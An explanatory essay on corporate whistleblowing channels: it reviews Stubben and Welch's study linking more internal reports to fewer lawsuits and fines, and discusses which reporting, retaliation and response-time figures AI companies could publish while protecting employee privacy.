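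Executives who want few whistleblower reports can easily get that result. In NAVEX's *Whistleblowers are a sign of healthy companies*, accounting professors Stubben and Welch write that many leadership teams had a stated goal of zero reports, and that a company can reach it by not telling employees about the reporting system or by making them uncomfortable using it. In a 2014 survey by the law firm Freshfields Bruckhaus Deringer, nearly 30% of managers said their company actively discouraged whistleblowing.

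A staff survey can help tell the two explanations apart. If a company asks everyone whether they saw a serious problem in the past year and whether they told anyone with authority, it can estimate how many people stayed silent. Ten reports suggest much less silence if 12 people say they saw a problem than if 200 do. Several people may have seen the same problem, so the company would also need to ask roughly what each person saw.

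### Stubben and Welch's study

The strongest evidence that heavily used reporting channels help a company comes from data on lawsuits and government fines. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies. The study measured how many reports each company received, how much information the reports contained and how often managers reviewed them. NAVEX supplied the data but withheld names and the text of the reports.

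Stubben and Welch tested two opposing predictions. Companies with more reports should later face more lawsuits and fines if reports mainly reflect how many problems a company has, but fewer if reports let managers fix problems early. They found that higher report volume was associated with fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits.

The two professors described an earlier version of their study, covering more than 900 companies, in the CLS Blue Sky Blog post *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018). The post gives the size of the effect when companies' use of the system differs by one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average company and one that uses its system more than five-sixths of companies do.

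| Period after the reports | Pending lawsuits | Total settlements |
|---|---|---|
| Next year | 3.9% fewer | 8.9% lower |
| Next three years | 6.9% fewer | 20.4% lower |

The study also found no evidence that active internal systems led to more reports to regulators. This offers some reassurance to executives who fear that a hotline will encourage staff to complain to the government.

These are associations from a study that didn't randomly assign hotlines to companies. Companies that used their systems more were also more profitable, and in a subsample of large companies, those with weaker corporate governance used them less. Financial Advisor's *Whistleblowing can signal that your firm is doing something right* quotes the observation that larger and more profitable companies can spend more on governance in general. Good managers might therefore encourage reports and avoid lawsuits by other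 means. Stubben and Welch controlled for related characteristics, but they couldn't observe everything that makes a company well run.

Some of the likely errors would hide a benefit from reporting. A company with serious problems, for example, should attract both more reports and more lawsuits. More reports are nevertheless associated with fewer lawsuits, which makes it more convincing that reports do some good.

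These results are only weak evidence about AI safety. About 55% of the reports concerned human resources, 8.1% workplace safety and 0.7% accounting. A manager who hears about harassment can often stop it before the victim sues, whereas an engineer's warning about a model may describe a harm that has never happened and might not lead to a lawsuit for years. The study supports the general claim that managers can use what employees tell them, but it can't show that a hotline would stop a dangerous launch.

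### What AI companies disclose

None of the six companies in AIWI's table regularly publishes how many reports it receives, how quickly it answers them or how many people complain of retaliation. OpenAI has published targets for its response times but no record of how often it meets them. During a review of its Responsible Scaling Policy with METR, Anthropic informally shared some information on the use of its channel. Its commitment to review the channel doesn't oblige it to publish the results.

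The companies should already have some of these numbers, because Anthropic's policy and California's SB 53 both require quarterly updates to directors. Since much of the counting is already necessary, the main drawback of publishing totals would be embarrassment or the loss of someone's privacy.

### Figures that would let outsiders judge

AIWI proposes most of the figures below. One addition, the share of launch concerns answered before release, would suit AI companies because a correct answer there can come too late to matter.

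| Figure | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per 100 employees, by subject and channel | Whether people use the channel for safety concerns | A low count can reflect fear or few problems |
| Anonymous share over time | Whether trust is growing | A new web form can raise it without any change in trust |
| Time to acknowledge and to decide | Whether the company keeps its own deadlines | Staff can close cases quickly without examining them |
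| Launch concerns answered before release | Whether an answer could still affect the decision | A company can send a quick and empty reply |
| Concerns that led to a new test, safeguard or delay | Whether speaking up changes anything | Many concerns are mistaken, so a low share may be right |
| Retaliation complaints, and the share upheld | Whether people say they suffered and the company agrees | People who fear retaliation may not complain of it |
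| Reporters who left within a year, compared with similar colleagues | Penalties that nobody called retaliation | Unhappy people may both report more and leave more |
| Satisfaction with the process, and appeals | Whether people felt that someone listened | Those who had a bad experience may not reply |
| Staff who know the channel and trust it | Whether silence comes from ignorance or doubt | Staff may not believe that the survey is anonymous |

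AIWI cites a figure that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. This figure doesn't show how likely an internal reporter is to suffer retaliation. It would be the same whether one in five internal reporters did or one in 5,000. It may also be high partly because an employer can't easily punish someone who has told only the SEC if it doesn't know who she is. To estimate the risk, a company would have to count everyone who reported internally, including those who suffered no retaliation.

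Small numbers also limit what a company can learn from the departure figure. Suppose 30 people raise safety concerns in a year and six of them leave within 12 months, twice the three expected from the 10% departure rate among similar colleagues. If reporting made no difference, six or more would leave by chance about 7% of the time. If 300 people raised concerns and 60 left, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. As with promotions, a company might need several years of data to draw a conclusion.

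### Privacy when the counts are small

The outcomes that matter most to employees would often involve very few people. At the rates published by NAVEX and JD Supra, a company with 92 reports a year would get about three retaliation complaints a year and uphold about one every two years. Colleagues might guess who was involved from such small numbers, as they might with disciplinary figures.

Statistical agencies often replace small counts with a phrase such as "fewer than five", but a reader can sometimes work out the hidden number by subtraction. If a company reports 40 cases in total and lists 20 about workplace conduct, 12 about security and six about expenses, the hidden figure for retaliation must be two. To prevent this, the company would have to hide a second category or give only a range for the total.

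An outside body could instead collect figures from several companies and publish them together. This would protect individuals better and give more reliable averages, but the combined figures could conceal one company's bad record. To prevent that, an independent auditor could examine each company's cases in confidence and publish whether it met its deadlines, treated people who raised concerns the same as their colleagues, and told its board about unresolved concerns. Welch told Financial Advisor that he would ideally like whistleblowing reports to be public but doubted that this would ever happen. An auditor's findings would give outsiders much less information than the reports themselves, but no one would have to publish an engineer's complaint.
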